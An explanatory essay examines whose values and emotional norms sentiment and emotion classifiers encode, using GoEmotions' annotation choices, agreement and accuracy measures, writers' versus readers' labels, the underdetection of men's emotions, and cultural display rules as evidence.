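# Whose values and emotional norms sentiment and emotion classifiers encode

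## How a classifier learns to label sentiment and emotion

A sentiment classifier is a program that rates how positive or negative a text is. An emotion classifier labels a text with emotions such as anger, fear or joy. Both learn what counts as correct from texts that people have labelled, and people sometimes disagree about what a sentence expresses. In 2022, when the US Supreme Court was about to end the federal right to abortion, one tweet quoted a physician on how ill a pregnant woman would have to be before some states allowed the procedure: "How almost dead does someone need to be?" Many readers would label that anger. Others would label it fear, and someone skimming could take it for a sincere question about the law and label it confusion.

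*Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (Rao, Wang and Lerman, 2025) gives this tweet as an example of support for abortion rights. That label describes stance, which is whether a text is for or against a person, policy or claim, and it stays the same whichever emotion one picks. Sentiment is separate from stance, since people often support a policy in bitterly negative words. Researchers who score sentiment on a continuous scale call it valence. There is no agreed list of emotions. *Emotion Analysis in NLP* (Plaza-del-Arco, Curry and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 154 papers and found that most sort text into separate categories, most often the six "basic" emotions of the psychologist Paul Ekman: anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust and surprise.

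An annotator is a person or language model that assigns a sentiment or emotion label to a text. A dataset's annotator pool consists of all the annotators who labelled it.

### How GoEmotions got its labels

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) describes how developers usually build a classifier. They choose the task and the emotions, have people label some text, train a model on most of it, and check the model's predictions against the labelled text they held back. Each step involves choices, and GoEmotions is a useful example because its makers documented most of theirs. The dataset was released in 2020 and contains 58,009 English comments from the discussion site Reddit. Researchers still use it, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) chose it as the largest hand-labelled English dataset with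 fine-grained emotions.

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) filtered Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019. They removed forums full of adult or offensive language, then every remaining comment containing a word from their list of offensive and adult terms. They kept milder vulgarity because they thought it central to learning about negative emotions. They also read the comments that mentioned identity groups and removed those they judged offensive to an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation or disability. These decisions are defensible, since few people want a chatbot trained on slurs, but as a result the annotators never saw some of the angriest comments on Reddit.

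The team also wanted the sample to cover a range of emotions, but the comments had no labels yet. They trained a small trial model on about 2,200 comments that they had reviewed themselves, used it to guess the emotion in each remaining comment, and removed some of those expressing common emotions. The researchers' own reading of the reviewed comments therefore shaped the sample before the annotators saw it. This left 315,000 comments from 482 forums, from which they drew at random.

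Demszky and colleagues then revised the list of labels over two trial rounds, covering about 5,000 comments, in which annotators could suggest missing emotions. They added six, among them disappointment, pride and relief, and cut boredom, doubt, heartbroken, indifference and calmness, which annotators rarely chose or could not agree on. The final list has 27 emotions plus neutral. The researchers acknowledge that the agreement they later measured is partly due to choosing labels people found easy to interpret. If a dataset's creators delete labels for low agreement, the finished dataset will show more agreement than annotators had when they read the comments.

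The 82 annotators were all native English speakers from India. Three of them labelled each comment, and two more did so if the first three had no label in common. They were not shown who wrote the comment or which forum it came from. They were told to mark every emotion they were reasonably confident the writer was expressing, and to choose neutral if they were not certain of any. An annotator who was unsure about a dry or understated comment would therefore label it "neutral" rather than "unclear".

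Did it matter that the annotators all came from one country? Demszky and colleagues deal with this in a footnote. They cite earlier research finding that the emotion judgements of Indian and US English speakers "largely occupy the same dimensions". It is a real reason but a thin one. The research they cite concerned tone of voice: American and Indian listeners judged recorded speech, where pitch and pace carry much of the feeling, and a Reddit comment has neither. Sharing dimensions is also a weaker thing than agreeing on cases. Two groups can both distinguish amusement from annoyance and still put the same sarcastic remark on opposite sides of the line. Elsewhere in the paper the authors are more cautious. They list the all-Indian pool among the dataset's potential biases and say such biases probably affect both the labels and any model trained on them. (Critics have gone further and called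 many of the labels plain wrong.)

The last step is aggregation, which turns several people's labels into one answer. For training, Demszky and colleagues kept a label only if at least two annotators had chosen it. If two of three annotators mark the physician's question as anger and one marks it as fear, anger becomes the correct answer and the training data keeps no record of the fear label.

At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but this was a lenient test because annotators could tick several labels, a shared "neutral" counted, and the hard cases got two extra chances to produce a match. At least three annotators agreed on a label for only 31%. For the remaining comments with a match, about 63% of the total, the best-supported label was chosen by exactly two annotators and passed over by at least one other. The team released every annotator's individual choices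 along with the combined labels, so anyone can try a different rule for combining them.

### From labels to a model

Demszky and colleagues started with BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. They added a final layer that produces 28 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each label. Each number serves as the model's probability that the label applies.

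For each comment in the training set, the model then produces its 28 probabilities, and a formula compares them with the annotators' labels to calculate a penalty for each label. If the model gives a label probability p, the penalty is −log(p) when the annotators chose that label and −log(1 − p) when they did not. For example, if the annotators marked anger, the penalty is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and about 1.61 at 0.2. The training program adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to reduce the total penalty, and it goes through the whole training set about four times.

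The model's predictions count as more correct only when they get closer to the labels that at least two annotators chose, whether or not those labels match what the writer of the comment felt.

A classifier partly learns which words go with which emotions. In GoEmotions, "thanks" goes with gratitude and "lol" with amusement, and the trained model does best on emotions with obvious markers like these. It does worst on emotions with few training examples. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 12,823 training comments labeled only as neutral and 39 labeled only as grief. The original model never identified grief correctly on the test set.

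### Measuring agreement and accuracy

Researchers use one family of measures for how well annotators agree with each other and another for how well a classifier matches the annotators.

Cohen's kappa belongs to the first family. It corrects raw agreement for the agreement two people would reach by luck. If p_o is the share of texts on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, then

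κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 tweets and each finds anger in 40. They both say "anger" on 30 tweets and both say "no anger" on 50, so p_o is 0.80. By chance, they would both say "anger" on 0.4 × 0.4 of the tweets and both say "no anger" on 0.6 × 0.6, so p_e is 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.52. Kappa is then 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

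Annotator agreement in GoEmotions, measured by kappa, varies widely by emotion. Demszky and colleagues drew two annotators' choices at random for each comment and got a kappa of 0.75 for gratitude but 0.31 for anger, 0.24 for disgust, 0.23 for disapproval and 0.19 for annoyance. The annotators therefore agreed well on gratitude and rather poorly on emotions common in political arguments. High values also need careful interpretation. Rao and colleagues had two graduate students label 100 abortion tweets after two training sessions, and kappa for anger was 0.63. Training people together makes them more consistent, but kappa does not measure whether other readers would recognise the labelling habits they now share.

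The second family treats the human labels as the truth (the "reference labels") and counts the cases where the classifier's labels differ. Suppose 40 of 100 tweets have the reference label "anger", and the classifier labels 50 tweets as angry, including 30 of those 40. The right-hand column below gives real figures from Rao and colleagues' check of their anger classifier on 997 hand-labelled tweets.

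| Measure | Definition | Example with 100 tweets | Anger in the abortion tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Of the texts with the emotion, the share the classifier finds | 30 / 40 = 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Precision | Of the texts where the classifier reports the emotion, the share that have it | 30 / 50 = 0.60 | 0.54 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67 | 0.70 |
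| False positive rate | Of the texts without the emotion, the share where the classifier reports it anyway | 20 / 60 = 0.33 | 0.57 |

The classifier found anger in roughly 74% of the 997 tweets, while the human coders found it in 41%. The bottom row shows that the classifier reported anger in more than half of the 586 tweets where the coders saw none. Its F1 score, the number most papers put first, still looks respectable at 0.70.

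The effect of these errors on a comparison between groups depends on whether the error rates differ between the groups. If the rates are the same for men and women, the classifier shrinks any real gap between them. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by recall minus the false positive rate, here 0.98 − 0.57 = 0.41, so a true difference of ten percentage points would show up as about four. If the error rates differ, the classifier can produce a gap where none exists. If men and women were equally angry, at 41% of tweets each, but the false positive rate were 60% for men's tweets and 54% for women's, perhaps because of differences in wording, men would appear about 3.5 points angrier. A single error rate for all the tweets does not show whether the rates differ between men and women.

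### What a high test score shows

Demszky and colleagues reserved a random tenth of the labelled comments for the final test. Their model reached an average F1 of 0.46 over the 28 labels, and 0.69 when they grouped the labels into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. Testing on held-out comments helps detect whether a model has merely memorised its training data, but not whether it has learned the annotators' shared habits, because the test labels come from the same 82 people, following the same instructions and two-vote rule. If that pool tended to label deadpan complaints as neutral, a model that did the same would score higher than one that correctly labelled them as annoyance.

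*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much scores depend on this match. It compares classifiers on ten datasets, including GoEmotions, all reduced to joy, sadness, anger and fear. The scores are macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the four emotions. On the GoEmotions test comments, two models trained on GoEmotions' own labels scored 0.77 and 0.78. The same two models averaged 0.61 and 0.52 when trained on other emotion datasets. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a general language model given instructions but no training examples, scored 0.56.

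GPT-6 Luna's deficit on GoEmotions is unusual. Over all ten datasets it averaged 0.71, about one point behind a model trained separately on each, which suggests that it is not poor at recognising emotions in general. Part of the GoEmotions deficit may reflect the habits of that dataset's annotators, which a model can learn only from their labels. This comparison can't show how much, because the datasets also differ in platform, instructions and mix of emotions, and GoEmotions has by far the most training data, which helps any model trained on it. Piccolo and colleagues do establish that a model that scores well on one dataset can do much worse on others. One of their two trained models lost 16 points on average when they tested it outside the dataset it was trained on, and the other lost about 10.

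### Who uses the output

Academic researchers are the best-documented users of these classifiers. Rao and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on nearly 10 million tweets about abortion from 2022 and reported that men "consistently express more anger and disgust" while women express more fear and sadness. They list as a limitation that emotion classification is an "inherently subjective task". *Politics of Feelings* (2026) applies a classifier for eight emotions to 1.7 million speeches in the US Congress from 1973 to 2024 and compares the parties.

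There is less information about how sentiment and emotion classifiers are used outside universities. Rao and colleagues note that journalists and campaign strategists already treat Twitter as a proxy for public opinion. Demszky and colleagues list detecting harmful online behaviour, which is a job for platforms, among the purposes of emotion recognition. Mohammad writes that governments use the tools to follow public views on policy. He also lists an existing use in the military, policing and intelligence, where the tools track how groups of people feel about a government, and he marks it as controversial.

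A recent example comes from immigration enforcement. *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (The Intercept, 2025) describes a contract document from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. ICE wanted a company to monitor social media for threats, and also to sort posts about the agency into positive, neutral and negative and regularly report the number of negative references. It had not awarded the contract when the article appeared. *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026) reports that the agency then bought a monitoring product called Tangles in September 2025, which can run sentiment analysis on a target's posts. An error in such monitoring could attach to a named person, which is a different harm from misleading a journal article's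 readers with a biased average.

### The argument in four premises

The worry is that a chart of anger in a public debate partly reflects how a particular set of annotators interprets people's emotions. This claim depends on four premises, which require different kinds of evidence.

1. **Readings differ in patterned ways.** People from different groups, or with different values, tend to disagree about a text's emotion in a consistent direction. If disagreement were only carelessness, one pool would be about as good as another. Few datasets allow a check, because, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found, few of their makers record who the annotators were.
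2. **The annotator pool and the voting rule select among those readings.** Some selection always happens, as the lost vote for fear illustrates. The open question is whether it regularly favours the same people. Mohammad thinks it does, and warns that majority voting usually captures only the emotions that a majority group perceives.
3. **The model reproduces the selection.** Training pushes in this direction by design. A model also brings along patterns from the text it saw before anyone showed it a label, so the copy need not be exact, and it could be worse than the original.
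4. **Users take the output as a fact about the speakers.** "Annotators like these would probably mark this tweet as angry" turns into "this person is angry". A user who kept to the first wording could live with the other three premises.

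## Whether a label records what the writer felt or what a reader saw

A label such as "anger" can stand for four things. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, separate the emotion the writer felt, the emotion the writer expressed, the emotion a reader attributes to the writer, and the emotion the reader feels when reading the text. For short, these are felt, expressed, perceived and evoked emotion.

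*EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) illustrates the difference with the headline "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final". The journalist probably meant only to report the result, while Italian and French readers had strong and opposite feelings about it. A political equivalent is "The Supreme Court has overturned Roe v. Wade", a plain report of the 2022 abortion ruling.

| Meaning | Football headline | Court ruling |
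|---|---|---|
| Felt: what the writer felt | Unknown; an Italian reporter may have been overjoyed | Unknown; the reporter may have been dismayed or delighted |
| Expressed: what the writer meant to convey | No emotion | No emotion |
| Perceived: what a reader thinks the writer felt | Probably nothing, though a French fan may suspect gloating | Probably nothing, though a reader who distrusts the outlet may suspect satisfaction or regret |
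| Evoked: what the text makes a reader feel | Joy in Italy, misery in France | Anger or grief among supporters of abortion rights, joy or relief among opponents |

Averaging readers' ratings does not solve the problem in the bottom row. Buechel and Hahn had people rate about 10,000 sentences on five-point scales, once for the writer's emotion and once for the emotion the sentence would evoke in an "average reader". Suppose half the readers of the court ruling would rate it 1, the most negative score, and half would rate it 5. The average is 3, the same score as a sentence about a bus timetable, so a chart of such averages would make a divided public look indifferent. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) also covers the emotions of people involved in the event, here the patients, doctors and lawyers. Giving the whole text one label hides the differences between their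 feelings too.

When a reader responds to a text with a post of their own, the emotion the text evoked in them becomes the emotion they felt as a writer. Anger at the court headline, for example, is the writer's own emotion in a post about it. Studies of public reactions to the ruling usually aim to measure what the writers of such posts felt.

Dataset makers do not all ask annotators the same question. Štajner (2021), in *Exploring Reliability of Gold Labels for Emotion Detection in Twitter*, compared 13 emotion datasets. Annotators judged the emotion of the writer or speaker in five of them, the emotion of the text itself in four, and the emotion of the reader in one. The makers of the other three did not specify. GoEmotions is among the five, so even its careful labels record the emotion that annotators perceived in the writer, which may differ from what the writer felt.

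### How far writers and readers disagree

Bagdon and colleagues tested how often the emotion a writer feels matches the emotion they express. They asked 1,101 social media users in the UK and Ireland to supply 7,200 of their own posts, each combining text with an image. The writers named the main emotion they had felt during the event behind the post and the main emotion in the post itself. The two differed in about 10% of posts, from 2% for joy to 15% for disgust. But in 60% of all posts, and 78% of posts about anger, writers reported fewer emotions in the post than they had felt.

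Readers agreed with each other more than with the writers. Bagdon and colleagues had three readers label each of 1,440 posts. The F1 score was 0.57 between readers and 0.47 between readers and writers. Taking the majority vote of the three readers raised the score against the writers only to 0.48. Voting can remove mistakes that readers make independently, but not a misreading that most of them share. For example, one writer had posted a picture to commemorate a mother who had died. One reader understood this and chose sadness. The other two chose joy, one of them guessing that the man in the picture had made the woman proud, so a majority vote would make joy the correct label.

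*Performance Evaluation of Emotion Classification in Japanese Using RoBERTa and DeBERTa* (2025) describes WRIME, a Japanese dataset in which both the writers and outside readers rated the strength of eight emotions in the same posts. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) cites the finding that the readers tended to underestimate the writers' emotions, especially anger and trust. If readers of English do the same, some of the abortion tweets in which Rao and colleagues' coders saw no anger came from angry writers. Some of the classifier's many false positives would then have correctly identified anger that the coders missed.

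### A test with the GoEmotions labels

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Can Third Parties Read Our Emotions?*, using the 27 emotions of GoEmotions plus neutral. They recruited 123 US social media users, who uploaded 729 of their own posts and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed. Labels from the writer of a text are first-party labels, and labels from anyone else are third-party labels. Li and colleagues treat the first-party labels as a record of the writers' "private states". This is a slight stretch because they asked what each post expressed, so a writer who had been frightened but hidden it had no reason to tick fear.

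Six other people then labelled each post. Three were in-group annotators, who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three were out-group annotators, who differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the writer's labels, macro-averaging the scores over the emotions.

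| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 with 28 labels | F1 with 7 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Out-group | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

All of these scores are low, partly because there are 28 labels, and a reader who picks joy when the writer picked excitement is marked wrong. Li and colleagues therefore merged the labels into joy, love, anger, surprise, fear, sadness and neutral, which raised every score by about 0.15. The number of labels explains a good part of the shortfall, but even with seven broad choices, readers often picked a different label from the writer's.

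The voting rule also lowers recall, because it drops secondary emotions that only one of three annotators noticed. Of the writers' posts with any emotion, about 62% had at least two labels and 22% had four or more. The language models lead because of their higher recall. They ticked more labels than the human groups did, and their labels were correct about as often as those of the in-group annotators.

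Posts also leave out information that a reader would need to tell what the writer felt. One writer introduced a pet ("Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove") and ticked love, excitement and optimism, but a stranger would probably not have guessed all three. Many posts were replies from Reddit discussions that the annotators did not otherwise see.

Some labels from both writers and third parties are odd. Two of the researchers checked the writers' labels, with a third settling disagreements, and judged that 9.2% had no reasonable basis in the post. One writer gave a stranger kind advice about a quarrel and labelled the post neutral, while the third-party label was caring and optimism. Another writer described feeling "emotionally numb" and having few people to talk to, and the third-party label was approval, which is hard to explain except by carelessness.

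Annotators who resembled the writer (the in-group) matched the writer's own labels slightly better than those who didn't. The in-group vote's F1 was higher by 0.04 with 28 labels and by 0.02 with seven. When Li and colleagues scored annotators individually, the averages were 0.30 for the in-group and 0.28 for the out-group. Their comparison of median F1 per post can exaggerate this gap, with 0.29 for the in-group vote and 0.00 for the out-group vote. A median of zero means only that the out-group vote matched none of the writer's labels on at least half the posts. If the in-group vote matched none on slightly fewer than half, the medians would be far apart even though the two groups performed almost alike.

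A reader who shares the writer's age, gender and race therefore still agrees much more with other readers than with the writer. The study was too small to show which of the three traits helps. It also did not test shared dialect, which research on in-group labels for African American English suggests may matter more.

### Classifiers miss men's emotions more often

Researchers can also use first-party labels to check whether a classifier works less well for some writers than for others. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. The posts came from 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female, and each post had one of 16 mood tags, such as lonely, furious or excited. These tags are probably closer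 to felt emotion than the labels in Li and colleagues' study, though people also use them to tell others how they are.

Smirnov and colleagues ran 18 models on the posts. Nine were trained classifiers or lexicons (lists of words with fixed emotional scores), and nine were openly available language models. The researchers reduced every output to positive, negative or neutral and counted two kinds of error. In a valence error, the model labeled a post positive when its writer had chosen a negative mood, or the reverse. In a salience error, the model labeled an emotional post neutral.

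Smirnov and colleagues fixed their analysis of the classifiers and lexicons in advance. Valence errors were significantly more common for men in all 18 combinations of model and sentiment, 43 of 45 combinations of model and broad emotion, and 115 of 144 combinations of model and mood tag. Error rates were never significantly higher for women. The language models, which the researchers added later as an exploratory test, also made more errors on men's posts.

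To show what this does to a comparison, they calculate how large a difference would appear between women and men who felt exactly the same. If a model misses a share e of women's posts with some emotion, and a share e + Δ of men's, the apparent difference is

k̂ = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

If a model misses 30% of women's lonely posts and 40% of men's, it finds 70% and 60%, so women look about 17% lonelier even if both groups write lonely posts at the same rate. The gap created by such errors exceeded 10% in 48% of the model and mood tag combinations and reached 50%. For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues note that earlier research measured a 40% increase in sadness in the US after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

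That comparison overstates the effect somewhat, because the formula compares a group of only women with a group of only men, while real samples are mixed. With the same error rates, a forum whose share of women fell from 60% to 40% would appear only about 3% less lonely.

The apparent difference also depends on the emotion. Averaged over the models, it was 24% for excited, 17% for furious and 12% for anxious, but only 5% for angry and 4% for annoyed. Rao and colleagues found that women express more fear and sadness about abortion and men more anger. If their classifier has the same weakness, part of the women's lead in fear and sadness could come from the classifier missing these emotions in men. The men's lead in anger would, if anything, be underestimated. This is only a possibility, because Smirnov and colleagues did not count confusions between two negative emotions, such as fear and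 anger.

Smirnov and colleagues suspected that so many different models share this problem because annotators might misread men's texts and the models might then learn from their labels. They checked this with enISEAR, a dataset that Troiano, Padó and Klinger describe in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019). Writers completed sentences such as "I felt disgust when ...", each naming one of seven emotions. Troiano and colleagues removed the emotion word from the 1,001 English texts, and five other people guessed what each writer had most likely felt.

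Readers' individual guesses were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% of the time for women's. After a majority vote, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%. Men wrote between 40% and 46% of the texts for each of the seven emotions, so the gap isn't simply due to men being given harder emotions. Human readers therefore have the same trouble with men's texts, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The significance test for the individual guesses (P = 0.001) wrongly treats five guesses about the same text as independent, and the result for majority votes only just passes the usual threshold (P = 0.047).

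The check also can't show whether annotators misread men or men write texts that give any reader less evidence of what they felt. Either would produce these numbers. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because the lexicons also got men's posts wrong more often, and their scores are for single words, so they don't depend on anyone's reading of a post. A better choice of annotators could correct misreadings, but it wouldn't help where the text contains no evidence of the feeling.

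### Should writers' own labels be the standard?

Smirnov and colleagues argue that emotions are "best described by the person experiencing them". A good practical reason to agree is that when annotators share an error and the classifier learns it from them, it can only be found by checking against the writer's own label. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out such errors, since Bagdon and colleagues found that readers agreed with each other more than with the writers.

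But writers can mislabel their own feelings too. Smirnov and colleagues cite research showing that men have more difficulty describing their feelings. If that affects the mood tags men choose, some of the "errors" on men's posts come from wrong tags rather than wrong predictions. Nobody else can check such a tag, so Li and colleagues kept the 9.2% of labels that looked wrong to them.

Writers also follow emotional norms. A hurt man may tag his post "annoyed" because that is easier to admit, and Bagdon and colleagues list this social desirability bias as a limitation of their data. In such cases, the first-party label reflects the writer's ideas about which emotions are proper instead of the reader's. First-party labels also depend on which writers are willing to supply them. Bagdon and colleagues filled their studies of joyful posts within days, but those for disgust, anger and fear took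 months.

To avoid the cost, researchers have tried using emotion hashtags that writers added themselves. Štajner took 210 tweets that ended in a hashtag such as #anger or #fear, removed the hashtag, and gave the tweets to six trained annotators. For 42.4% of the tweets, none of the six chose the emotion in the hashtag. For fear, the figure was 71.4%. The annotators hadn't misread all of these tweets. In some, fear was the subject, as in a quotation about courage, and in others it was what the writer expected somebody else to feel. A hashtag therefore isn't a reliable record of what the writer felt, even though the writer added it.

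Even good first-party labels can't add information that a text lacks. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports on a model trained with the labels that writers had given their own posts on Vent, another site for sharing emotions. On broad emotion categories, it scored 0.40 against the writers' labels and 0.47 against those of outside readers. The model presumably matched readers better because, like them, it had only the words.

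For some purposes, the reader's view is the right one to record. A moderator may need to know whether readers find a message threatening, and a campaign may want to know whether a speech sounded bitter to undecided voters. Li and colleagues accept that either expressed or perceived emotion can be a valid target, depending on the use. They object only to substituting one for the other.

The objections to writers' labels show that they are imperfect evidence of what the writers felt, but give no reason to think that strangers' labels are better. Researchers should test claims about what writers felt against the writers' own labels whenever they can get them. A claim about an audience needs labels from that audience, which has to be described more specifically than "readers" when the text is about abortion.

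### What a study of public opinion needs

A study that reports how angry people are about a court ruling needs to measure felt emotion, but expressed emotion is enough if it reports only how people present themselves in the debate. In practice, the labels usually record perceived emotion, as judged by strangers who saw the post without its context, and a majority vote has often removed the minority's reading. The writer may have left some feelings out, and the reader may miss or mistake some of what remains.

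Rao and colleagues write that men "express" more anger about abortion, which is a weaker claim than that men feel more of it. But it is still a claim about the writers, and people other than the writers labelled the tweets used to check the classifier.

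## Norms for showing, reading and valuing emotion

An annotator who labels a stranger's post has to infer the writer's feeling from signs in the text, and people learn to read such signs from those around them. An emotional norm is a shared expectation about when people should feel or show an emotion, how others read its signs, or how good the emotion is. For example, a widow who doesn't cry at her husband's funeral may be following a norm about showing grief. A guest who concludes that she didn't love him is applying a norm about reading emotion, and an aunt who admires her composure is applying a norm about which emotions are good.

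### Rules, readings and ideals

The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild wrote about "feeling rules", people's ideas of what they ought to feel in a given situation, in *Emotion Work, Feeling Rules, and Social Structure* (1979). She treats these rules as the part of an ideology that deals with emotion. Someone who thinks abortion is a private medical matter and someone who thinks it is killing will probably disagree about whether a woman should feel relieved afterwards. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen used a narrower term, "display rules", for norms about what people show. A frightened nurse who keeps a calm face is following a display rule, while a belief that she shouldn't be frightened at all would be a feeling rule.

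Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries about display rules for *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008). People generally endorsed showing more emotion to members of their own groups than to outsiders. Individualistic and collectivist cultures differed in how much expression they approved of overall. In *The Paradox of Multilingual Emotion Detection*, De Bruyne (2023) cites research in which Chinese people were more reticent than Americans about expressing love. A classifier that measured love by counting declarations of it would therefore find less love among Chinese writers than among American ones, even if both groups felt it equally.

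People also read emotion differently across cultures. De Bruyne describes studies in which American respondents saw emotions as arising within a person, while Japanese respondents saw them as arising between people. In one of these experiments, by Yukiko Uchida and colleagues, Japanese participants inferred more emotion from a photograph of an athlete with teammates than from one of an athlete alone, while Americans inferred more from the athlete alone. Annotators who read emotion as the Japanese participants did may lose more information when a dataset presents a comment without the surrounding conversation.

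The psychologist Jeanne Tsai uses the term "ideal affect" for the feelings people would like to have. In 2006 Tsai and colleagues reported that European Americans valued excitement more, and calm less, than Hong Kong Chinese did. All these findings are averages, so an annotator's country is only a rough guide to that annotator's norms.

### How norms get into a dataset

GoEmotions has a label for excitement but none for calm, which was dropped for practical reasons. The resulting set of labels still fits the European American emotional ideal better than the Hong Kong one. A model trained on these labels can classify a forum as excited but not as calm.

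The list also includes two opinions, approval and disapproval. Demszky and colleagues define approval as "having or expressing a favorable opinion", and disapproval as having or expressing an unfavourable one. Someone who writes that the court decided a case correctly is expressing an opinion and may feel little about it, but under this definition the sentence expresses an emotion.

Another problem is that the emotion words of some languages may not match Ekman's six emotions, the most common list. De Bruyne cites Portuguese *saudade*, a melancholic feeling of incompleteness, and Russian *toska*, an anguish without a specific cause, as words without a clear translation. She adds that Tahitian has no word for sadness. Even when dictionaries give an equivalent, such as Russian *gnev* for anger, the two words may not cover the same cases.

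Developers can also build in a judgement about which emotions are good before anyone reads a text. GoEmotions annotators chose from a table of emotions that the researchers had already grouped by sentiment. It listed pride as positive and remorse as negative, although many religious teachers value remorse above pride. The instructions encouraged annotators to ignore the grouping whenever they saw fit. Demszky and colleagues later found that the emotions annotators tended to choose for the same comments formed clusters that closely matched the grouping. This supports the grouping somewhat, but less than it appears to, because annotators could see it while they worked.

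GoEmotions annotators were supposed to choose "neutral" when in doubt. Neutral made up 26% of all labels, while annotators ticked a box for comments that were hard to label in only 1.6% of cases. If a writer comes from a culture of understatement and the annotator is used to more open expression, this rule can lead the annotator to record the writer's restraint as an absence of feeling.

In *BRIGHTER*, a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues instead told annotators that a factual statement can imply an emotion. Their example is a report that an earthquake has killed hundreds of people in the writer's home town. A careful annotator could label that sentence neutral under the GoEmotions rule and sad under the BRIGHTER one.

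Filters for swearing depend on norms about showing emotion. The GoEmotions team kept mild vulgarity because of its link with negative emotions, assuming that people swear mainly when they are upset. In the finished dataset, "fuck" is the word most strongly associated with anger. Muhammad and colleagues excluded texts with "excessive expletives", but people would judge what is excessive differently on a football forum than in a parish newsletter.

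GoEmotions annotators saw each comment without its context, so they had to rely on what the words usually mean among people they know. Mohammad worries that if a finished system recognises only some ways of expressing an emotion, its users may come to see those as normal and the rest as invalid.

### The dispute over GoEmotions

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, took 1,000 random GoEmotions comments and asked its own labellers whether each original emotion label was reasonably accurate. It found "strong errors" in 308 of them. It particularly blames the decisions to withhold the comments' context and to use annotators from India for a site full of American jokes and politics.

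Surge has a commercial interest in this result. Its article contrasts Google's annotators with its own, who are native speakers of US English and heavy users of Reddit, and ends by inviting readers to work with the company. The method also has problems, because the labellers judged existing labels instead of labelling the comments afresh, and Surge doesn't report how often they agreed with each other. The true share of bad labels could still be near 31%, but the count depends on the judgement of people working for a competitor.

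The examples are easier to check than the total. Surge announces 25 examples but lists only 19. Those 19 fall roughly into three groups, although a few could go in more than one.

| Kind of disagreement | Number | Examples, with the GoEmotions label | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 8 | "These 2 are repulsive little kids" (approval); "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." (love) | Checking annotators' work |
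| Unfamiliar idiom | 8 | "daaaaaamn girl!" (anger); "hell yeah my brother" (annoyance) | Annotators who know the slang |
| Difference of norm | 3 | "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" (neutral); "Hi dying, I'm dad!" (neutral) | A decision about what counts as expressing emotion |

Several of the errors look like reactions to a single word. A comment about how hard it is "to be sad these days" got the label sadness, and an insult ending in "I hope you're trolling" got optimism. Nationality explains these errors poorly, since English speakers in India know that "repulsive" isn't praise. Surge calls the annotators "non-fluent" but also quotes the statement that all of them were native English speakers, so it seems to treat American English as the only kind.

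Surge's complaint about idiom is much stronger. Four of the eight idioms use swearing or a mild oath to express delight or admiration, and annotators who knew the slang would probably have labelled them correctly. One of the other four is doubtful. Surge reads "[NAME] wept", which GoEmotions labels as sadness, as the exasperated expression "Jesus wept". But Demszky and colleagues masked names only in the released data, and their annotators saw the originals. If the comment named somebody who had really cried, the annotators were right, and they knew this from a name that later readers of the dataset can't see.

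Knowing slang isn't enough to label the last three examples. A campaign slogan with six exclamation marks could express excitement or state support. A person who tells a deadpan joke may be expressing amusement or only causing it. The third example is a mocking imitation of people who blame Donald Trump for everything ("Orange man caused this!!!!!"). Surge objects to its neutral label but doesn't say which label is right, and amusement, annoyance and disapproval all seem possible.

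Surge picked its examples, so their proportions may not hold for all 308. But the examples show that the headline figure includes both errors that any competent reader would correct and choices that reasonable readers would make differently. American Reddit users hired as annotators would make those choices by their own norms. That is sensible for a study of what American Reddit users meant, although the in-group annotators in Li and colleagues' study were only slightly better than outsiders at judging what writers meant. Relying on those norms is harder to defend for a classifier that people will apply to everyone's English.

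### Annotators who speak the language

Recent multilingual datasets try to match annotators to texts. Fluent speakers labelled the nearly 100,000 texts in BRIGHTER, which are mostly in languages with few emotion datasets. Muhammad and colleagues used crowdsourcing sites to find annotators for English, Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar. These sites have few speakers of many of the other languages, so they recruited people directly.

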